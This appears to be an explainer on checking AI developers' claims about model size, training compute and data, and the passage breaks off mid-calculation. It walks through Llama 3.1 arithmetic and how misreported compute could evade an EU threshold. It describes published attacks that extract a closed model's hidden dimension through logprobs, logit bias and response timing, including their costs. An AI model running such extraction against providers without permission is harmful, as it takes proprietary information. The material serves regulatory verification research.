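# Checking what AI developers say about model size, training compute and data

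## The three figures and how they constrain each other

Three figures describe the scale of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the amount of computation used in training. Some developers publish all three, while others publish one, give only hints, or disclose nothing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it is unusual for developers to report training compute.

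European Union law places extra duties on the developer of a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and proposals for international agreements on AI would cap or monitor the same quantity. A verifier, meaning anyone who checks a developer's claims, such as a researcher, auditor, regulator or foreign government, can seldom look inside the company. But the verifier can compare model size, training compute and data with one another, and with the chips, time and electricity used, because these quantities are related by arithmetic.

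### What the figures count

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model's size is how many of them it has. They are stored in large tables arranged in layers. The model turns text into output by multiplying a list of numbers by these tables, one layer after another. The length of the list that passes from layer to layer is called the hidden dimension. The hidden dimension and the number of layers largely determine the model's size.

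In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so it has two sizes, total and active. A model with 1 trillion total parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs the memory of a very large model but does as much arithmetic per word as a dense model with 50 billion parameters. Anyone who quotes "the size" of such a model without specifying total or active can mislead readers by a factor of 20.

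Developers count training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amount of text in a token depends on the method used to split the text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3's method fits 3.94 characters of English into a token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. The same text would therefore come to almost a quarter more tokens under the older method. If a developer trains on the same trillion tokens twice, the total used to calculate compute is two trillion, though only one trillion are distinct.

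A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed in training. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. For example, an NVIDIA A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

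In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across the full body of text. Later training, or "post-training", teaches it to follow instructions and improves skills such as coding and reasoning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning, the main form of later training, at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That ratio is a poor guide to newer models, because reasoning models get much of their skill from later training in which they generate long answers and learn from the ones that score well. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of its methods or of how it divided its compute. A figure for training compute therefore needs a note on which stages it covers.

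### Two ways to estimate training compute

One estimate counts the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the computer multiplies an incoming number by each active parameter and adds the product to a running total, so this forward pass takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations because, as *CWM* (2025), a report on an open code-writing model, explains, it needs two sets of multiplications: one for the effect of the parameters and one for the effect of the inputs from the previous layer. Two operations forward and four backward make six. *UberWeb* (2026),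 a paper on multilingual training data, still uses this rule as the standard approximation, with active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

The formula for training compute leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. According to the derivation in *CWM*, this step adds 6 × text length × hidden dimension × number of layers operations per token, a small addition for short texts but a large one for very long texts.

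The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Multiplying the first two terms gives chip-hours. One chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. Its methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

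The two groups disagree about which route to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can, since the hardware route usually requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware route to regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. Both have a point, and the choice depends on what information the verifier can get. Chip-hours leave traces with other companies, such as the cloud provider that rents out the chips, while token counts usually don't.

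### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with more documentation than most developers give. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts it at 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The first formula gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP,

which is also the figure that Meta states. The match is no surprise and proves little, since Meta very probably got its figure by the same multiplication.

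The chip-hours are more informative. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes in the family, lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for the largest. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta's engineers report a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%, the second formula gives

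30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4×10^25 FLOP.

The second result is 16% above the first, and known causes explain most of the gap. One is attention, which raises the first result. It adds about 4% at the main run's text length of 8,192 tokens, but Meta also trained on roughly 800 billion tokens while lengthening the texts in stages to about 131,000 tokens, at which length attention adds two thirds. Counting all 800 billion at the full length raises the total to about 4.1×10^25 operations; Erben and colleagues get 4.06×10^25 from their own detailed calculation. Idle time may also lower the second result. Meta's engineers report that useful training filled a little over 90% of the elapsed time, so if the chip-hours include the interruptions, the second result falls from 4.4×10^25 to about 4.0×10^25. The two results then agree to within a few percent. However, Meta's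 paper can also be read as adding the 800 billion tokens to the 15.6 trillion, which would bring the first result nearer to 4.3×10^25.

The smaller Llama models on the same card, with about 15 trillion tokens each, are a harder test.

| Model | 6 × parameters × tokens | Reported chip-hours | Estimate from chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Utilisation at which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 1.46 million | 2.1×10^24 | 14% |
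| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 7.0 million | 1.0×10^25 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 30.84 million | 4.4×10^25 | 35% |

The two estimates for the 8B model differ almost threefold, whereas the methods differed by at most a factor of two in earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite. Attention accounts for perhaps a quarter more operations if the small model followed the same recipe as the large one. The rest of the gap may come from poor utilisation or from hours spent on later training, but Meta gives no breakdown. There is no sign of bad faith, but on Meta's own published numbers, one method puts the 70B model at the European threshold and the other puts it well below.

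An outsider can fully confirm the parameter count without trusting Meta, because anyone who accepts the licence can download the model and count the parameters. The published dimensions give the same answer. Each of the 126 layers, with a hidden dimension of 16,384, holds about 3.19 billion parameters, which makes 401.6 billion. The two tables that translate between tokens and lists of numbers add 4.2 billion, for a total of 405.8 billion. Meta evidently calculated the carbon emissions on the card from the chip-hours, since the ratio is the same for all three models (about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour at 700 watts per chip), so the emissions can't be used to check the hours. A reading from an electricity meter could. Meta gives the proportions of the training data (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text) but no list of sources.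 The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, finds no details about training data in Meta's report, which is fair as a judgement of what Meta says about the contents but harsh given that it published the proportions.

### What a false figure drags with it

Suppose a developer with exactly this model wanted to declare 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Because the parameters are public, it would also have to declare 3.7 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. It would have to reduce the declared chip-hours from 30.84 million to about 6.3 million, or else claim a utilisation of 8%, which no competent team would accept on a run of this cost. On 16,384 chips, the declared training time would fall from 78 days to 16, and the electricity for the chips from 21.6 gigawatt-hours to 4.4. The model would also perform suspiciously well for its declared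 training compute, because test performance tends to rise with compute. The developer would therefore need five or six false figures, and employees, landlords and power companies would know the true value of some of them.

A developer can tell a small lie about its compute without making its other figures implausible. Utilisation can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so a developer that misstates its compute by a factor of 1.5 can explain the difference with that figure alone. The number format can account for a further factor of two, since the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its peak in 16-bit. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is generous, and a developer near a legal threshold would seldom need to misstate its compute by that much to appear below it.

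A more serious weakness is that false figures can still agree with each other, and agreement is all the two formulas test. A developer who cuts the reported tokens and chip-hours by the same factor produces a perfect match. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot expose fraudulent reporting when the developer supplies the inputs to both. The comparison becomes more convincing only when at least one input comes from an independent source, such as a cloud provider's bill.

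A verifier cannot work out all three figures from one. Training compute, for example, fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with nearly the same training compute: Gopher at 5.46×10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla at 5.63×10^23. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb for the ratio of tokens to parameters is unreliable, because developers depart from it when they want a small model that is cheap to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and the 8B model on nearly 1,900.

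### Who gains from a wrong figure

Developers have a clear motive to mislead regulators about compute. Erben and colleagues note that a developer could escape the duties that come with a large model by reporting too little compute for a training run or by not reporting the run at all. They add that if the threshold for these duties moved with the largest known training run, leading companies could shift it by choosing what to disclose, and a company that wanted a higher threshold would have reason to overstate its compute.

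Wanting to impress investors can favour either high or low figures. A huge training run suggests that a company has the chips and money to keep competing, which favours a high figure for compute or size. A low figure for a good model suggests skill and high profit margins, and the attention that DeepSeek-V3 drew with a reported training cost of $5.6 million shows how valuable such a figure can be. Rivals are mostly a reason to disclose nothing, because they can estimate the cost of producing each answer from the number of active parameters and learn part of the training method from the token count and data mix.

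Copyright holders care more about what the data contains than how much of it there is. A developer that fears a lawsuit has reason to describe its sources loosely, and "publicly available sources", the phrase on Meta's card, covers a great deal of copyrighted text. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, so a company that trained on chips it was not supposed to have would want to understate their number, their type or the hours they ran, and therefore its training compute.

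These motives do not show that any particular company has lied. They are still useful to a verifier, because the same company speaks to several of these audiences at once, and a figure inflated for investors is awkward to repeat in a filing to a regulator.

### Four separate questions

The question "Is the developer telling the truth?" is too broad to check. It consists of four questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

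1. Is the declared figure right? For Llama 3.1 405B the answer is yes for parameters, and probably yes for compute to within 20% or so, provided that Meta's chip-hours are honest.
2. Is anything undeclared? A developer can account perfectly for one training run and keep another secret. No formula applied to the declared run will reveal it. The verifier has to start from the chips and ask what all of them were doing.
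3. Is the served model the one described? Most leading models are available only through an API, a paid interface through which outsiders send text and receive the output. The developer could have a regulator test one version and then serve customers another. With downloadable weights a user can at least be sure which model is running.
4. Was certain data used? Fifteen trillion tokens may or may not include a particular novel, and the total is the same either way. Evidence has to come from the training files, from court proceedings, or from the model itself, for example through membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data.

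## Recovering a model's dimensions from its API

When a developer offers a model only through an API, outsiders cannot count its parameters as they can with Llama 3.1 405B. They have only the returned text, the response time, and sometimes a few numbers that the provider sends with the text. In 2024, two research teams used those numbers to calculate the hidden dimension of OpenAI models, in the cheapest cases for a dollar or two. OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs. NightVision, a method from July 2026, works with a more restricted API, but it gives a rougher estimate and costs tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

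### Why output scores reveal the hidden dimension

A language model picks its next token by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 of them in GPT-4's case. The final layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, whose length is the hidden dimension. The model computes the scores by multiplying this list by a table that is the same for every prompt. The few thousand numbers in the hidden state therefore determine all 100,000 scores, so the scores cannot vary independently.

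A toy model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its fixed table sets the score of "cat" to the first hidden number and the score of "dog" to the second. The score of "sat" is their sum, and the score of "ran" is twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden state | cat | dog | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
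| C | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the four scores. In every column, row C is twice row A minus row B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, so the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. The rank can't exceed the hidden dimension, and with enough varied prompts the two are almost always equal.

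Computers round their numbers, so in practice no row is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into independent patterns and sorts them by strength. Strength drops sharply between the patterns that come from the model and those that come from rounding, and the number of patterns before the drop is the hidden dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open models and came within one of the published figure for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 against a nominal hidden dimension of 768, and on closer inspection found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

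### OpenAI's models in 2024

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. A token's log probability is its score minus an amount that is the same for all tokens under a given prompt. OpenAI also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower a token's score by up to 100.

Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They boosted four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely, and read all five log probabilities. They then subtracted the boost and compared each token with the unboosted one to get the differences between the original scores. They repeated this for other tokens and prompts until the table was large enough. The table needs only slightly more tokens and slightly more prompts than the hidden dimension, so it does not have to cover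 the whole vocabulary.

OpenAI gave them permission to try five models and confirmed that all five results were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole final table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
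| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team withheld the two GPT-3.5 figures at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta developed a very similar method at the same time and published an estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They still estimated 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measured figure. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

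That correction is less certain than the measurement. Developers often choose dimensions that aren't powers of two, as OpenAI did with babbage-002, and the measured range includes 4,608, a multiple of 512. The confirmation OpenAI gave Carlini's team was private and concerned other versions of the model.

### What the hidden dimension says about size

Finlayson and colleagues guessed from gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension of 4,096 that it had around 7 billion active parameters, as most known models with that dimension do. They added that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model. This caveat matters more now that such models are common. Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but the Llama model has 1.24 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 30.5 billion, of which 3.4 billion are active. A verifier who knew only the hidden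 dimension could be wrong about total size by a factor of about 25.

The measurement is more useful for checking a declared design than for guessing an unknown one. If a developer tells a regulator that its model has a hidden dimension of 12,288 and an exact measurement gives 8,192, the statement is false, however many layers the model has.

Finlayson and colleagues also proposed a way to help check whether the served model is the one described. A model's fixed final table confines the score lists it can produce to a small region of the space of possible lists. In tests on Pythia, a family of open models, they could use this region to tell one saved version of a model from the versions saved just before and after it. A regulator could record the region for the version it tested and later check whether the public API's outputs still fall inside it. If they fall outside, the developer has changed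 the final table. A match is weaker evidence, because the developer may still have altered the hidden instructions or retrained the layers underneath.

### How the providers restricted their APIs

According to the Carlini team's blog post about the work, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the affected companies in December 2023 and waited 90 days. Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias together with log probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias. After OpenAI's change, logit bias still influenced which token came out but no longer changed the log probabilities that the API returned, as a customer noticed in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* on OpenAI's developer forum.

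OpenAI has since restricted log probabilities further for its reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error message for GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must leave out both log probabilities and the temperature setting, which controls randomness, whenever reasoning is on. They can switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol or the most capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

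When an API still returns log probabilities, they can reveal more than the hidden dimension. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to determine which number format a model uses for its output scores. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format. This is the format used when the model runs for customers. The hardware estimate of training compute depends on the format used in training, which may differ.

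### NightVision: one log probability at a time

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume an API that returns only the token the model chose and its log probability, and does not let the outsider set a logit bias. Their method, NightVision, still builds a table of scores, but it can fill in each entry only when the model happens to choose that token.

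Suppose that repeated sampling from the toy model has produced "cat", "sat" and "ran" under prompt A, and "cat", "dog" and "sat" under prompt B. Only "cat" and "sat" have known scores in both rows, so they form the common set. A useful table needs a common set larger than the hidden dimension, so for a real model the outsider needs thousands of tokens that have each appeared at least once under every one of thousands of prompts.

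Ordinary prompts are useless for this because the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. NightVision searches for prompts that spread the probability over many tokens, such as five random characters drawn from Arabic, Braille, emoji and other sets. It also raises the temperature to 2, the maximum on most APIs, which flattens the probabilities further. Together, these steps reduced the 100 most likely tokens' share of the probability to 14% for one good prompt, compared with 34% for a poor one.

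Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and sampled each up to a million times. A rough calculation shows why they needed so many samples. Suppose all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely. After a million samples from one prompt, the chance that a given token has never appeared is about 1 in 22,000, and around 40% of the vocabulary would have appeared under all 20,000 prompts. After half a million samples per prompt, practically no token would have. NightVision loosens the requirement that tokens appear under every prompt by discarding the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until the remaining table is complete.

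The table is noisier than the one Carlini and colleagues could build, and the strength of its patterns fades gradually instead of dropping suddenly. NightVision finds the point where the curve of pattern strengths bends most sharply and rounds it up to a multiple of 128.

### Depth and parameters from response time

The second half of NightVision uses time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. For a very long prompt, most of that delay goes into attention. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, and every layer repeats them. Ellis and colleagues therefore model the delay as

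time ≈ β × layers × (prompt length)² × hidden dimension + α.

The researchers time open models with known dimensions to find β, which reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and α, a fixed overhead. Then they time the unknown model at several prompt lengths, plug in the hidden dimension found in the first half of the method, and solve for the number of layers.

The parameter count follows from a standard recipe. For a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, it comes to

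parameters ≈ 2 × vocabulary × hidden dimension + 13 × layers × (hidden dimension)².

For that model, which has a vocabulary of 128,256, 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives about 444 billion, 9% too many. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it gives 3.2 billion, which is close to the number of active parameters but only about a tenth of the total, because the formula does not count inactive experts.

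An error in the hidden dimension partly cancels in the parameter count. If the estimate of the dimension is 23% too low, the timing formula gives a number of layers that is 30% too high, and the second formula then gives a parameter count that is 23% too low, instead of the 41% it would be if the number of layers were correct.

### How accurate it is

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. They were within 10% for twelve models, including four for which they were exactly right. The worst errors, 49% to 64%, were for dense models in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 8B, even with the largest budget, the method searched between 1,655 and 3,077, well below the true 4,096. The method tends to underestimate when it has too few samples, and an outsider can't detect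 this if the model's true dimension is unpublished.

The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Ellis and colleagues suggest that these models settle faster because each token passes through only a small part of the network. Another possible explanation is that none of the mixture-of-experts models in the test was wider than 2,048, and the dimensions of narrow models are easier to recover in general. The 9% may not hold for the much wider mixture-of-experts models that leading companies may be running.

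Given an accurate hidden dimension, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters. When the team instead used NightVision's own estimates of the hidden dimension, at the full budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average errors for these larger models were around 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Below 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%. Even these results benefited from information that would be unavailable for a secret design, because Ellis and colleagues looked up each model's internal proportions for the parameter formula where they could.

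With an error of 53%, the estimate for a model with 400 billion parameters could fall anywhere from 188 billion to 612 billion. That may be precise enough to refute a wildly inaccurate claim about size, but a regulator could not use it to determine which side of a compute threshold a model falls on, unless the model is far from the threshold.

### What it would cost

Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 2×10^11 tokens are needed for models with billions of parameters. In their largest runs, each call used about 40 tokens, including one output token and about 31 tokens for a standard system prompt, the text a chat model receives before the user's message. At that rate, the minimum is about 5 billion calls.

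OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An OpenAI rate card gives $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor that tracks these prices, gives $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | Minimum budget (2×10^11 tokens) | Largest budget in the tests (8×10^11 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $22,000 | $88,000 |
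| GPT-6 Sol | $440,000 | $1.8 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.2 million | $8.8 million |

The Astra row is hypothetical, since Astra returns no log probabilities. An outsider who could leave out the system prompt might pay less than half these sums. Making 5 billion calls would also take 231 days at OpenAI's highest standard limit for Astra, 15,000 requests a minute. OpenAI accepts large jobs in batches at half price, but 2×10^11 tokens would fill its largest batch queue about 13 times.

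To reach an error of 30% or less, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues would have. That older attack may still be possible on some models. Ellis and colleagues write that most providers no longer let users bias scores, but a current OpenAI help page still documents logit bias for some models. One version of the older attack needs logit bias but no log probabilities. It raises a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the size of the bias then gives the score. The best variant took 3.7 queries per score, or about 62 million queries for a hidden dimension of 4,096. At GPT-6 Sol's prices and nine tokens per query, that would cost roughly $1,600. It is unclear whether Sol accepts logit bias, and small random differences between the provider's servers could spoil the measurements.

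### Trying it on a closed frontier model

Ellis and colleagues report no test on any closed model, and several features of commercial services make such a test difficult. The method cannot be used on GPT-6 Astra because the first half requires log probabilities, which Astra does not provide. An outsider who wants to estimate Astra's size has to use other evidence, such as how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly, or its price and output speed.

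Response times are still visible, but hidden reasoning makes them hard to interpret. The first word of Astra's answer arrives after an unknown number of reasoning tokens, so the delay no longer measures how long the model took to process the prompt. Ellis and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen models they tested, but Astra's customers can only turn it down to "low".

The timing formula also needs a value for β, and a secret system's hardware is unknown. If the system is twice as fast as assumed, the model looks half as deep. Ellis and colleagues switched between two types of NVIDIA chip without losing much accuracy by timing other models on the second type. Outsiders can't do this when a company serves only its own secret models. Speed can also change while the model stays the same. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights (*Changelog*,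 2026). If the speedup applied to reading prompts, an outsider using the old calibration would have underestimated the depth by 29%. OpenAI also sells a Fast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, which could make a 100-layer model look as if it had 40 layers.

Batching adds noise because a commercial server processes requests from many customers together, so the delay depends on what everyone else is sending. Ellis and colleagues didn't have this problem because they sent one request at a time to a chip they controlled. Averaging over many requests at different hours would help with random delays but not with a permanent difference in how the provider runs the model. Caching is easier to deal with. By default, OpenAI can keep the processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours, and a repeated prompt then skips most of the work the outsider wants to time. Starting every prompt with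 fresh random text avoids this.

It is also uncertain whether the method would work on much wider models. The widest models in the test had a hidden dimension of 4,096, while Llama 3.1 405B has one of 16,384. For a model that wide, the method would need a common set of more than 16,384 tokens, and the full budget was already too small for Llama 3.1 8B.

A cooperative developer could remove most of these problems by giving a regulator private access with logit bias and log probabilities enabled. The 2024 attack would then need about 67 million queries for a model with a hidden dimension of 16,384. At nine tokens per query, these would cost just under $9,000 at Astra's list price and take about three days at its rate limit.

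The developer could also tamper with the result. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider can add columns to the final table after training and feed them random noise, weak enough to leave the answers almost unchanged. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. This makes a model look bigger, which might suit a company seeking investors. A developer that wanted its model to look smaller to a regulator would have to remove dimensions that the model uses, which would probably reduce its quality.

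## Estimating GPT-5.5's size from the facts it knows

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026) but has not published its parameter count. By the end of that month, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, had estimated it at about 9.7 trillion, using only the model's answers to factual questions. Two other researchers corrected the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Unlike NightVision, Li's method needs no log probabilities or response times, so it works on any model that answers questions in text.

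### Why obscure facts point to size

A model can't work out the founding year of a small town in Maine the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store the year in its parameters. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, the equivalent of nine yes-or-no choices. Experiments that Li cites found that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that holds a billion bits of facts must have at least 250 million parameters.

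Taken strictly, this limit is far too weak to be useful. Li's test has 1,400 questions. At 9 bits each, the answers come to 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A useful minimum would require knowing everything the model has stored. Li instead treats the questions as a sample and relies on the pattern that, among known models, larger ones store rarer facts. Because the size estimates come from this statistical pattern, they can be too high as well as too low.

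Facts are also better than reasoning problems for estimating size, because developers keep finding ways to make small models reason better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, open models of a given size gain about 2 percentage points a month. Li found no such gain in the recall of obscure facts between September 2023 and April 2026. The two researchers who corrected the size estimates tested this result in several ways, and it held up. If models of a given size did recall more facts over time, a line fitted to older models would overestimate the size of every new one.

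### The questions and the fitted line

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions each. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. For the harder ones, Li drew on Wikidata, a free database of facts, and on the publication records of computer scientists. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to tier 4 if the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers it correctly and the 32-billion-parameter one does not. All six models miss the questions in tier 7.

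| Tier | Example | Smallest reference model that knows it | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen3, 32 billion | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen3, 235 billion | 96% | 96% |
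| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 46% | 67% |
| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | none | 18% | 20% |

The percentages come from the revised version, with DeepSeek's reasoning switched on. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. In the first version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost one point. Some partial answers earned half a point. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

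Li then compared the scores of 89 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, with their sizes and fitted a straight line:

score = slope × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + intercept.

In the first version the slope was 0.147, so a tenfold increase in size added 14.7 percentage points. The line accounted for 91.7% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.917). Solving the equation for size gives the estimate for a closed model:

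parameters in billions = 10^((score − intercept) / slope).

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-largest estimate among the closed models in the main table, at 5.3 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line.

### The re-analysis and Li's reply

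Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan re-ran Li's code and found two main problems. One was that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although Li had written that tier scores could fall below zero. If a small model answers 10% of a tier correctly, gets 60% wrong and refuses the rest, its score for the tier should be −50%, but the code made it 0. That alone raises the model's overall score by 7 points, which corresponds to a threefold difference in size on the first version's line. Small models guess more than large ones, so the floor raised their scores most. This flattened the line and pushed up the estimates for the largest models.

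Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that at least two established researchers share. Without the floor and the flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan took the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices, and did not present the lower figure as the true size.

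Li accepted the criticism in a public reply, explaining that the paper, code and data had taken about four days to produce with AI agents and that nobody had reviewed them. The reply gave estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring choices, all on the original questions:

| Scoring | Line fitted to all open models | Line fitted to mixture-of-experts models only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 7.6 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
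| Half-point penalty, with floor | 8.3 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Half-point penalty, no floor | 3.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| One-point penalty, with floor (first version) | 8.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| One-point penalty, no floor | 1.9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

The first version's headline figure of 9.7 trillion is higher than the 8.8 trillion in the table because it was based on GPT-5.5's score with reasoning on. Li wrote that, given this spread, "no single point estimate is honest", and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

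The fit to open models doesn't settle which row is right. For the lines fitted to all open models, R² is 0.908 with no penalty and 0.878 with a half-point penalty and no floor, yet the first line's size estimate for GPT-5.5 is more than twice the second's. Removing the floor from the original scoring made the code match the paper's description but lowered R² to 0.784, the lowest of the five. The 1.5 trillion estimate is therefore no better supported than the larger ones.

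### The revised estimate, worked through

For the revised version, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and a floor is no longer needed. Li also cleaned up the questions and fitted the line to 93 open models, with an R² of 0.910. To test the line, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

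The new line has a slope of 0.159 and an intercept of 0.242, and GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%:

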